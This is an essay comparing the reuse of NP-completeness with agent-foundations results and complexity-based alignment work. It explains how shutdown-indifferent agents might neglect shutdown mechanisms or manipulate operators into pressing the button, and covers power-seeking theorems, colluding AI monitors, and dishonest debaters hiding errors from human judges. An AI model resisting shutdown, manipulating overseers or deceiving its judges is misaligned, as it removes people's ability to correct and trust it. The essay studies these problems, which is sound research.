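Blum's theorems hold for every measure that satisfies his axioms, so they don't help someone with a particular scheduling problem. The blog post *Rating FOCS 1973* (2013) judges how central that year's conference topics still are. It gives only one star to the theory of computable functions, which is closely related to Blum's work. The post explains that the subject is still important, but that theorists of computing now mostly study functions of much lower complexity.

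Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical instances, and average-case completeness comes closer to meeting that need. In 1986 Levin published a two-page paper on the theory of such problems. Each problem in the theory pairs a question with a probability distribution over its instances. Levin proved that a version of his tiling problem, with a roughly uniform distribution, is complete. If an algorithm solves it in polynomial time on average, then every problem in NP has such an algorithm for any reasonably constrained distribution.

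Ordinary reductions are not enough for a theory of average-case complexity. An algorithm that is fast on average may be very slow on rare instances, so a translation must not turn common instances of one problem into rare instances of another. Most of the usual translations do this. For example, one translation turns a 3SAT formula with 60 variables and 200 clauses into 520 numbers of up to 260 digits, with every digit a 0 or a 1. A random string of 260 decimal digits has this form with probability less than 10⁻¹⁸¹, and all 520 numbers must have it. An algorithm for subset sum could therefore fail on every translated formula and still be fast on almost all random instances.

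Gadgets cause the same trouble in other problems because they give the new instance a regular structure that random instances lack. Tiling avoids this because the border of the grid can hold almost any string. Roughly, the reduction writes a description of the checker there, followed by a compressed copy of the original instance. The description has a fixed length, so a random border has a fixed probability of beginning with it, however long the instance is. Few familiar problems have this freedom, and researchers have proved few natural problems complete in Levin's sense. Each result also holds only for its own distribution, and people with a problem to solve seldom know which distribution their instances follow.

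### Six conditions for reuse

Comparing these lines of work with reductions suggests six conditions that make it easy for other people to reuse a formal result.

1. **One agreed target.** Theorists who could not agree on a name for their field could still agree on whether someone had proved a problem NP-complete.
2. **Results that compose.** Every problem proved NP-complete can serve as the starting point for another proof.
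3. **Proofs that others can check quickly.** The reduction from clique to vertex cover takes a paragraph, and a reader needs no other theory to follow it.
4. **Many open cases within a student's reach.** Johnson proved bin packing NP-complete about a month after he first heard of the problem.
5. **Users outside the field.** Papadimitriou points out that other sciences have isolated negative results, such as Arrow's impossibility theorem in economics, but no general method for obtaining them. NP-completeness gave them one.
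6. **Value while the central conjecture is unproved.** A reduction is correct whether or not P = NP. If the classes are equal, it will carry fast algorithms from one problem to another.

The other three lines of work meet fewer of these conditions. The entries below are rough judgements, and a specialist might change some of them.

| Condition | Lower bounds | Blum's theory | Average-case completeness |
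|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | P ≠ NP, with many partial goals | No single target | Yes |
| Results compose | Seldom, except through reductions | Seldom | Yes |
| Quick to check | Seldom | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Cases for students | Few | Few about familiar problems | Few |
| Outside users | Few | Few | Potentially cryptographers |
| Value before the conjecture is proved | Limited, since known bounds are weak | Yes, since it needs no conjecture | Yes |

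The supply of problems for students to work on seems especially important. Average-case completeness has a clear target, and its reductions compose, but it still has few complete problems. In 1992, Sipser complained that research on lower bounds was short of problems of intermediate difficulty that might help explain the harder ones. He also thought a student could learn all the important work on P versus NP in a semester or two. In the 1990s, about 6,000 papers a year mentioned NP-completeness.

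Reductions also spread faster because they are useful to people outside complexity theory. The blog post *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought* jokes that complexity theory is the study of sophisticated "justifications for failure". NP-completeness justifies failing to find a fast algorithm. The three barriers do the same for failing to prove that none exists, but far fewer people attempt such proofs.

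In 1997 Papadimitriou offered his own list, writing that successful scientific ideas are "pervasive and invasive", elegant, methodical and open to variants, and that they meet a real need and answer a widespread dissatisfaction. Much of this matches the six conditions. A pervasive idea has many cases, an invasive one has users in other fields, and a methodical one produces proofs that others can imitate and check. But elegance and dissatisfaction do not distinguish the successful line from the others, since Blum's two axioms are also elegant and dissatisfaction with automata theory could have helped all four lines.

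Openness to variants is a better candidate for a seventh condition. NP-completeness gained a great deal from it, but the variants for counting problems, the PCP theorem and equilibria came after the basic method had caught on. Papadimitriou's list does not include being useful before the conjecture is proved, though he makes a similar point elsewhere in the paper when he praises NP-completeness for steering researchers away from unpromising directions.

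### Hindsight

Anyone who already knows which idea succeeded can find conditions that fit it. The comparison also cannot show which conditions are necessary, because it covers six conditions and only four lines of work.

Like Hopcroft, Levin and Karp foresaw what would happen. Levin expected his method to cover most important search problems, and *Complexity of Computer Computations* records Karp's prediction at the 1972 panel that the new material would quickly enter university courses. All three were right, but their confidence does little to explain why reductions spread, since the inventors of many forgotten ideas must have been confident too.

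The history of approximation is a better test, because one part of the field changed while its institutions stayed much the same. Johnson says that after Sahni and Gonzalez's 1974 paper there were only occasional results about single problems, and approximation algorithms remained a minor thread of research until 1991. The work that led to the PCP theorem then gave theorists a general problem to reduce from, with a large gap between its yes and no instances. Johnson describes an "explosion" over the next twenty years of proofs that problems are hard to approximate. This growth is to be expected if composition and a supply of manageable cases matter, but such a surprising theorem would have drawn people in anyway.

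Oracle constructions fit the conditions too. After 1975, complexity theorists routinely built pairs of contradictory oracles to show that known techniques could not settle a question. Baker and colleagues had given them a method to copy, and there were many pairs of complexity classes to try it on. The method had hardly any use outside complexity theory and did not spread beyond the field.

### Routine papers

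A method can spread because it makes papers easy to write. Papadimitriou calls NP-completeness a "fad", a "buzzword" and an "alibi" as well as a paradigm. He also describes an "allegorical" use, in which researchers invent a problem that nobody needs to solve and prove it NP-complete to show that some mathematical concept is messy.

The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of progress. Far more papers deal with reductions than with the three barriers, yet Aaronson and Wigderson regard the first two barriers as an important part of what researchers have learned about P versus NP since 1971. The six conditions help explain how often people reuse a result, which is different from how much they learn from it. A field could meet the first four and produce thousands of correct papers that nobody needs. Outside users provide some protection against this, because someone with a real scheduling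 problem wants to know about that problem, not whichever one is easiest to classify.

### SAT solvers and heuristics

SAT solvers, which search for satisfying assignments, often handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Johnson notes that simple methods for set covering also seem to come much closer to the best solution than their worst-case guarantees suggest. If NP-complete problems are so often manageable in practice, one might doubt the value of knowing that a problem is NP-complete.

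Johnson still thinks people should take the warning seriously. He says it is rare to see an algorithm for an NP-hard problem that always seems to find the best solution in polynomial time, even on real-world instances. His example is Concorde, a very successful program for the travelling salesman problem. Its median running time seems to grow exponentially in √n for n cities placed at random in a square, so going from 10,000 cities to 40,000 doubles the exponent.

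Good solvers give reductions a second use. Anyone who can translate a problem into SAT or integer programming can run an existing solver on it, which is one use of Pan and colleagues' catalogue. This requires a target problem with good solvers, but it does not depend on whether P = NP.

The theory does not explain why the solvers and heuristics work so well. Karp tried to explain this in the mid-1970s by analysing simple heuristics on instances drawn at random from simple distributions. He recalls that the work succeeded technically but "gained limited traction", because nobody could show that the random instances resembled those found in practice. Levin's theory has the same difficulty with distributions. In 2010 Karp still called the success of many heuristics a mystery.

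## Formal results in agent foundations and who has built on them

Agent foundations is a small field, and four of its main results have become known outside it. Those on program cooperation, corrigibility and logical induction came between 2014 and 2016 from researchers at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The fourth, on power-seeking, came from American universities a few years later. The papers share several authors. Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote those on program cooperation and corrigibility, Nate Soares those on corrigibility and logical induction, and Andrew Critch those on logical induction and power-seeking.

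### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player therefore earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

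The problem changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before they choose. In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No other program can take advantage of it, but adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make two copies defect against each other.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then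 P is true", they also prove P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A. The axioms prove both implications, since they follow from the code.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
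3. Together these steps show that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

Both programs therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate, even if they are written in different languages. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues credit the theorem to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft. They also found a procedure for predicting how any two programs of this general kind will play, and two of the researchers wrote software to run it.

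FairBot as described may search for a proof forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. He, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later published a collection of open problems. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved one of these in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). It concerns a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, playing against one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. They also checked the theory in Lean and extended it to programs with only partial information about each other. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another but might collude instead. In their experiments, programs that knew more about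 each other cooperated more, which is bad in that setting.

Other researchers studied the same question with a different method. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of such programs simulating each other ends after an average of 20 programs. Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer worked out which outcomes programs like this can sustain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof in an appendix, and *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) also cites the 2014 paper.

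Outsiders have made more technical use of this result than of the other three. Its proof takes a few lines, game theorists have a use for it, and students can work on particular pairs of programs. It composes less well than reductions do, because how two programs play each other seldom determines how either plays a third. Basic quantities are also unknown. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the subject, Levine (2026) lists as an open problem how long a proof two FairBots must be able to search for before they cooperate.

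### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain about the digit too, even if they haven't calculated it.

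"Logical Induction" gives a standard for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats a statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Prices change daily, while a slow process publishes more and more theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no such trader exploits is called a logical inductor.

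Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing. A logical inductor does not allow unlimited gains from limited risk, so it cannot keep the price at 50 cents.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of publishing theorems. Setting prices is difficult because they depend on what traders do, and traders respond to prices. For example, if a trader bought the statement "my own price is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, the trader would trade at every possible price. The definition rules this out by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither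 at some price in between. The construction combines more and more traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

Many properties follow from the criterion. The prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach $1 however hard they are to prove. If the digits of π look random to every fast program, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it is closed under operations they needed, and this closure also makes it suitable for reductions.

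They acknowledge that the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". The paper is hard to get into, at more than 120 pages with appendices. The same five people published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in 2017.

Logical induction has had less follow-up than FairBot. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extended the approach from beliefs to decisions. Their agents keep testing every hypothesis that a fast program can compute, and follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict. Abram Demski was at MIRI, and the other two were at Carnegie Mellon University. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on logical induction and calls it the "crown jewel" of its literature. Levine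 suggests combining logical induction with program cooperation, so that a program with no proof about its opponent could still act on a probability.

Like Blum's theory, logical induction gets many general theorems from a short definition, but these theorems give little help with any particular case. Proving that a logical inductor exists also answered the main question at once and left few smaller ones for a student to take up.

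### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. An agent that maximizes some quantity normally has a reason to resist, because it can achieve little once it is off. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarizes what they wanted from the agent:

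- it shuts down when someone presses the button
- it does not prevent anyone from pressing the button
- it does not cause anyone to press the button
- it makes sure that any new agents it creates behave the same way
- it otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is meant to achieve this by compensating the agent. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and 1 unit from shutting down if someone does. It would then gain by preventing a press. If a press also brings a bonus of 9 units, both cases are worth 10, and the agent has no reason to interfere.

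The bonus has to depend on what the agent does beforehand. For an action a, let N(a) be the utility the agent expects from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and S(a) the utility it expects from shutting down if someone does. The bonus is N(a) − S(a), so if someone presses the button, the agent expects S(a) + N(a) − S(a) = N(a). This is the same utility it expects if nobody does, so it chooses its actions as though nobody will ever press the button. This causes two problems.

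If the shutdown mechanism takes 0.01 units to maintain and has no other use, N(a) is higher without it. The agent therefore neglects it, either letting it decay or building helpers that lack it.

The other is known as managing the news. Suppose the agent's task is equally likely to yield 10 units of utility or none, so the agent expects 5. It could arrange for someone to press the button exactly when the task fails, for example by alarming its operators. If nobody presses, the task must have succeeded, so N(a) is 10. The bonus makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent has doubled its expected utility by causing people to press the button, without making the task any more likely to succeed.

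MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the results, concluded that no proposal had met all the requirements and that the problem was still "wide-open". Much of the later work came from outside MIRI. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley showed that an agent accepts shutdown if it is trying to maximize a person's utility and is unsure what that utility is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that the incentive to accept shutdown can disappear if the programmers misspecify the possible rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* shows how to modify any goal so that the agent meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for new agents.

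*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximizes a single discounted sum of rewards can meet all five of the paper's requirements in every decision problem of a certain kind. In these problems, one action shuts the agent down, with a reward of zero from then on, and another permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent counts the rewards it has tampered with. An agent that judged its future by its original rewards would see no gain in tampering.

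Philosophers have also taken up the shutdown problem and revised it. Elliott Thornley requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since it might be good for an agent to encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down.

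The problem therefore has many outside users but no agreed definition. A solution to Thornley's version may fail the original one, and two papers that both report progress may be about different problems. Karp, by contrast, could not have made his proofs easier by changing the definition of NP, because readers would have noticed that he had proved something else.

### Power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) examines whether agents would act to stay switched on and keep their options open whatever their goals. The agents it studies move among a finite set of states, each with a reward, and always follow the best possible policy.

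In a small example, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward chooses the outcome with reward 3, so it shuts down in two of the six cases and stays on in the other four. With 99 states to settle in instead of two, it stays on in 99 per cent of cases.

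The general proof uses symmetry. Suppose one action leads to a small set of outcomes and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the small one. If a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping that set's rewards with those of its copy produces a reward function that favours the larger set. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at most half of the permutations of any reward function favour the smaller set. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an agent can obtain from there over a range of reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2. A state that offers a choice between two permanent resting places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

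In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. They include that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is much less than seizing control of the world, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents gather resources at the expense of others.

His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If 98 Dreamland states were added to A and B in the small example, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 98 per cent of permutations. If the theorem describes real agents, most of them will go to Dreamland and the danger is easy to remove. But a sophisticated agent might instead treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting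 states is no guide to how it regards shutdown either.

The third objection is that an agent maximizes its own rewards, so the count of permuted rewards matters only if training could easily have produced them instead. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might be hard to find one that avoids bad behaviour. Theorems about permutations cannot settle the disagreement because it is about what training produces.

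According to Thorstad, most later theorems of this kind build on the same model. Turner wrote or co-wrote several, and his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published another in 2023. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses definitions close to Turner's and finds some truth in the claim, but argues that it predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of near-absolute power. Dmitri Gallow also finds that agents may favour keeping their options open, but points out that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

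### The six conditions applied

The entries below are rough judgements, like those for the other branches of complexity theory.

| Condition | Program cooperation | Logical induction | Shutdown problem | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | For particular pairs of programs | No | No, several rival lists | No |
| Results compose | Sometimes | Mostly within the original paper | Seldom | Sometimes |
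| Quick to check | Yes, if proofs have no length limit | No | Often | Yes |
| Cases for students | Some | Few | Some | Some |
| Outside users | Game theorists | Few | Philosophers and AI researchers | Mostly philosophers |
| Value while the main question is open | Yes | Yes | Partly | Depends on what training produces |

Program cooperation meets the most conditions, and outsiders have extended it further than any of the other results. This is weak support for the conditions, because there are only four cases and the judgements were made after the fact.

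### Explanations for limited reuse

Some of the researchers have blamed the lack of an agreed target. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle is that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution" to the problem of logical uncertainty, so they worked from a list of desirable properties instead. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which one of their programs could be the best possible, but ran into obstacles with every natural definition they tried.

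Another possible explanation is that the field is hard to enter. Levine tries to make entry easier by ending each section of the survey with an open problem for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. Levine also reports that supporters of simulation-based programs argue their approach is less mind-bending than Löb's theorem. Difficulty probably did hold back work on logical induction, but it explains much less about power-seeking, where the central argument takes a paragraph.

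Levine also compares AI safety to complexity theory, a comparison he credits to the mathematician Ravi Vakil. He writes that mathematics marginalized itself by treating computational complexity and cryptography as other people's subjects, and he hopes it will not do the same with AI safety. Complexity theory still flourished in the new computer science departments, but agent foundations has had no comparable place to develop.

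Funding for agent foundations has been scarce and has come from few sources. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of learning agents, is one of the field's longest-running programmes. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* describes her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker. *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, a proposal to extend her work, sought money through the funding website Manifund. It aims to find a better measure of a hypothesis's simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute. Complexity theory was not well funded in the 1970s either, but it had a regular government programme.

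The original institutions have also changed. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, closed in April 2024, and MIRI shifted its main effort from research to policy and public communication the same year. The work of 2025 and 2026 is spread across more institutions. Duclaux and colleagues are at ETH Zürich, Oxford, Toronto and several research institutes, and none is at MIRI. This could mean that the ideas now spread without a central institution, or that no group is left to train people in them.

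The introduction to Kosoy's interview makes a case for formal work similar to Altair's: without precise definitions, arguments about what it means for an AI to have goals turn into a "clash of intuitions". If the right definitions are still missing, as Altair thinks, one can argue that agent foundations is where complexity theory was in 1965, when nobody could show that two familiar problems were equally hard. Nobody could have predicted the discovery of NP-completeness six years later from how many people were reusing complexity theorists' theorems at the time.

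This reply is hard to refute, because it would apply equally well to a field that never finds its equivalent of Cook's theorem. But complexity theory already had one encouraging sign in 1965, when Cobham and Edmonds had separately reached the same notion of efficiency. Program cooperation shows a little of this convergence. McAfee and Howard both found the program that recognizes its own copies, and Duclaux and colleagues describe proof and simulation as two aspects of the same thing. Researchers who take up corrigibility, however, tend to change its definition. The commenter who told Altair that computation may be a one-off would expect the same to happen with most concepts in the field.

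## Alignment research that uses complexity theory

One line of alignment research borrows its definitions from complexity theory, mainly to study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers in agent foundations, by contrast, have had to invent most of their definitions.

### Debate and polynomial space

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

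Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to see what the game could achieve in principle. An algorithm that answers alone can decide the problems in P, and one that checks a certificate from a single debater can decide those in NP. An algorithm that judges two opposing debaters over polynomially many turns can decide every problem in PSPACE.

A short quantified formula shows why. Alice claims that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes all three of these clauses true:

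- x or y
- y or z
- not y or not z

Alice chooses x and z, and Bob chooses y. Alice sets x to true, waits for Bob to choose y, and then gives z the opposite value from y. All three clauses then hold, whichever value Bob chose. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, her claim would be false, because Bob could give y the same value as z and one of the last two clauses would fail. In both cases, the debater who is right can force a win, and the judge only has to check three clauses under one assignment.

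With 60 variables, the game has 2⁶⁰ possible playthroughs, but the judge sees only one of them. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so a reduction turns any other problem in PSPACE into a game of this kind. However, the debaters have to play perfectly, which may take exponential time.

Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting primes. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice says there are seven, and has to say how many are in each half of the range. She claims four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which Bob disputes. She then splits the three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. After two more rounds, they are disputing whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For primes below 2⁶⁰, the same procedure takes 60 rounds.

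### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of the game with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no remedy for this.

In one example, Alice claims that a number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Bob can run a fast primality test, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is not feasible. If he guesses, Alice divides the chosen range into ten again. After 300 rounds, his chance of having guessed right every time is about 10⁻³⁰⁰.

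Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so in this case lying is easier than refuting the lie. The PSPACE theorem is still correct, because it assumes debaters who can factor any number.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) required that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a wrong step because he can carry out the computation himself.

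Some steps in a computation may require human judgement, such as whether a medical study has an obvious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the person as an oracle, which answers questions but cannot be inspected. Their method must therefore relativize, meaning that it must still work when the computation consults an oracle, even though proofs that relativize cannot settle P versus NP. The PCP theorem and similar results let a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful prover, but they can fail when the computation consults an oracle. Using competing debaters instead of a single prover avoids this failure.

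The drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another theorem in the 2023 paper treats each answer as random. It assumes that a small change in the probabilities of the answers changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The number of human answers required then grows in proportion to K² and does not depend on the length of the computation. It can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step. (The constants in the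 Lean version of the proof are different.)

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing claims into smaller ones, but Bob now assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims instead of having to find the error. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example of the hidden divisor, Bob gives each range a one-in-ten chance of containing the divisor. Alice cannot give a better estimate, so she cannot reliably gain by challenging his.

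This protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Bob can defeat any argument that is sensitive to errors in its subclaims by assigning those subclaims low probabilities, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim counts as true when most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning it takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 99 steps that must all be right, ρ is 99.

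The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice at least a certain reward if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. It also shows that, against any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward, even if her argument is unstable. Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. That term is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to be small.

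The theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and became co-authors.

### A matching lower bound

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then developed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further.

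Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim that is in fact false. At most 49 can really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not, and Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of picking one of those at random. If she says that only 50 support it, there may be just one that does not, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

A five-level argument that divides each claim into 99 subclaims has about 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, one run of the protocol exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, and about 4,700 runs expose it with probability 99 per cent. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee holds only on average.

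Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions. Bob and the judge must together ask a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. When every subclaim has to be right, ρ equals q, so they save nothing over checking everything. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires some assumption about how human judgement works.

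### Who extended the result

Debate has a longer series of extensions than any of the four results from agent foundations, but a small group produced most of them. Irving or Christiano co-wrote every paper and post in the series until 2025. The work began to spread beyond this group in 2026.

Chen, Kalai and Xi, who are at MIT and had no part in the earlier papers, doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore uses a single prover. In one of its protocols, the prover cryptographically commits to all the questions and answers in a computation and proves that the conclusion follows from them. The verifier then checks some of the answers at random. If the conclusion would survive errors in 1 per cent of the answers, a prover must falsify more than 1 per cent to establish a false conclusion, and 200 random checks would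 find a false answer about 87 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues point out that this tolerance of errors is a special case of their own condition.

The complexity theorist Mario Szegedy, who helped prove the PCP theorem, is also a co-author of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, which measures how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates. A proof that some problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, where n is the input length, would therefore show that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for circuits of this kind is about 5n, so proving even this modest bound for debate would require progress on circuit lower bounds, one of the hardest parts of complexity theory.

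### Experiments with debate

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only a few pixels, which the debaters selected. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

Later experiments used language models as debaters and either people or weaker models as judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three of them, by Michael et al. (2023), Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024). These experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence.

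This comparison favours debate, because a consultant that is wrong half the time gives the judge no reason to trust it. A consultant that was usually right would be harder to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore adds another baseline, where the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. The paper tests whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for training a stronger model, which is closer to the original purpose of debate.

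Debaters may also become too capable for their judges to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes work from 2025 that compared debate with three other oversight games. At a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, debate had the highest success rate, but the rates for all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that weak models can judge strong ones in some settings, but not when the gap is too large.

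Li and colleagues find some support for debate in the experiments of 2023 and 2024. They also mention that developers have trained models on mathematical proofs with a similar method, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. However, the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for systems that act on their own. This caution seems right for such systems, because experimenters can score a judge only on questions whose answers they already know.

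### Impossibility results

Other researchers use reductions to show that supervision has limits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model's behaviour meets a given standard. The proof uses Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to every property of program behaviour except those that all programs have or none has.

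The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any program, we can build an AI system that runs the program and does something harmful if the program halts. The system is harmful exactly when the program halts, so a checker that was right about every AI system would solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same argument and notes that the theorem does not cover facts about a system's structure, such as its size.

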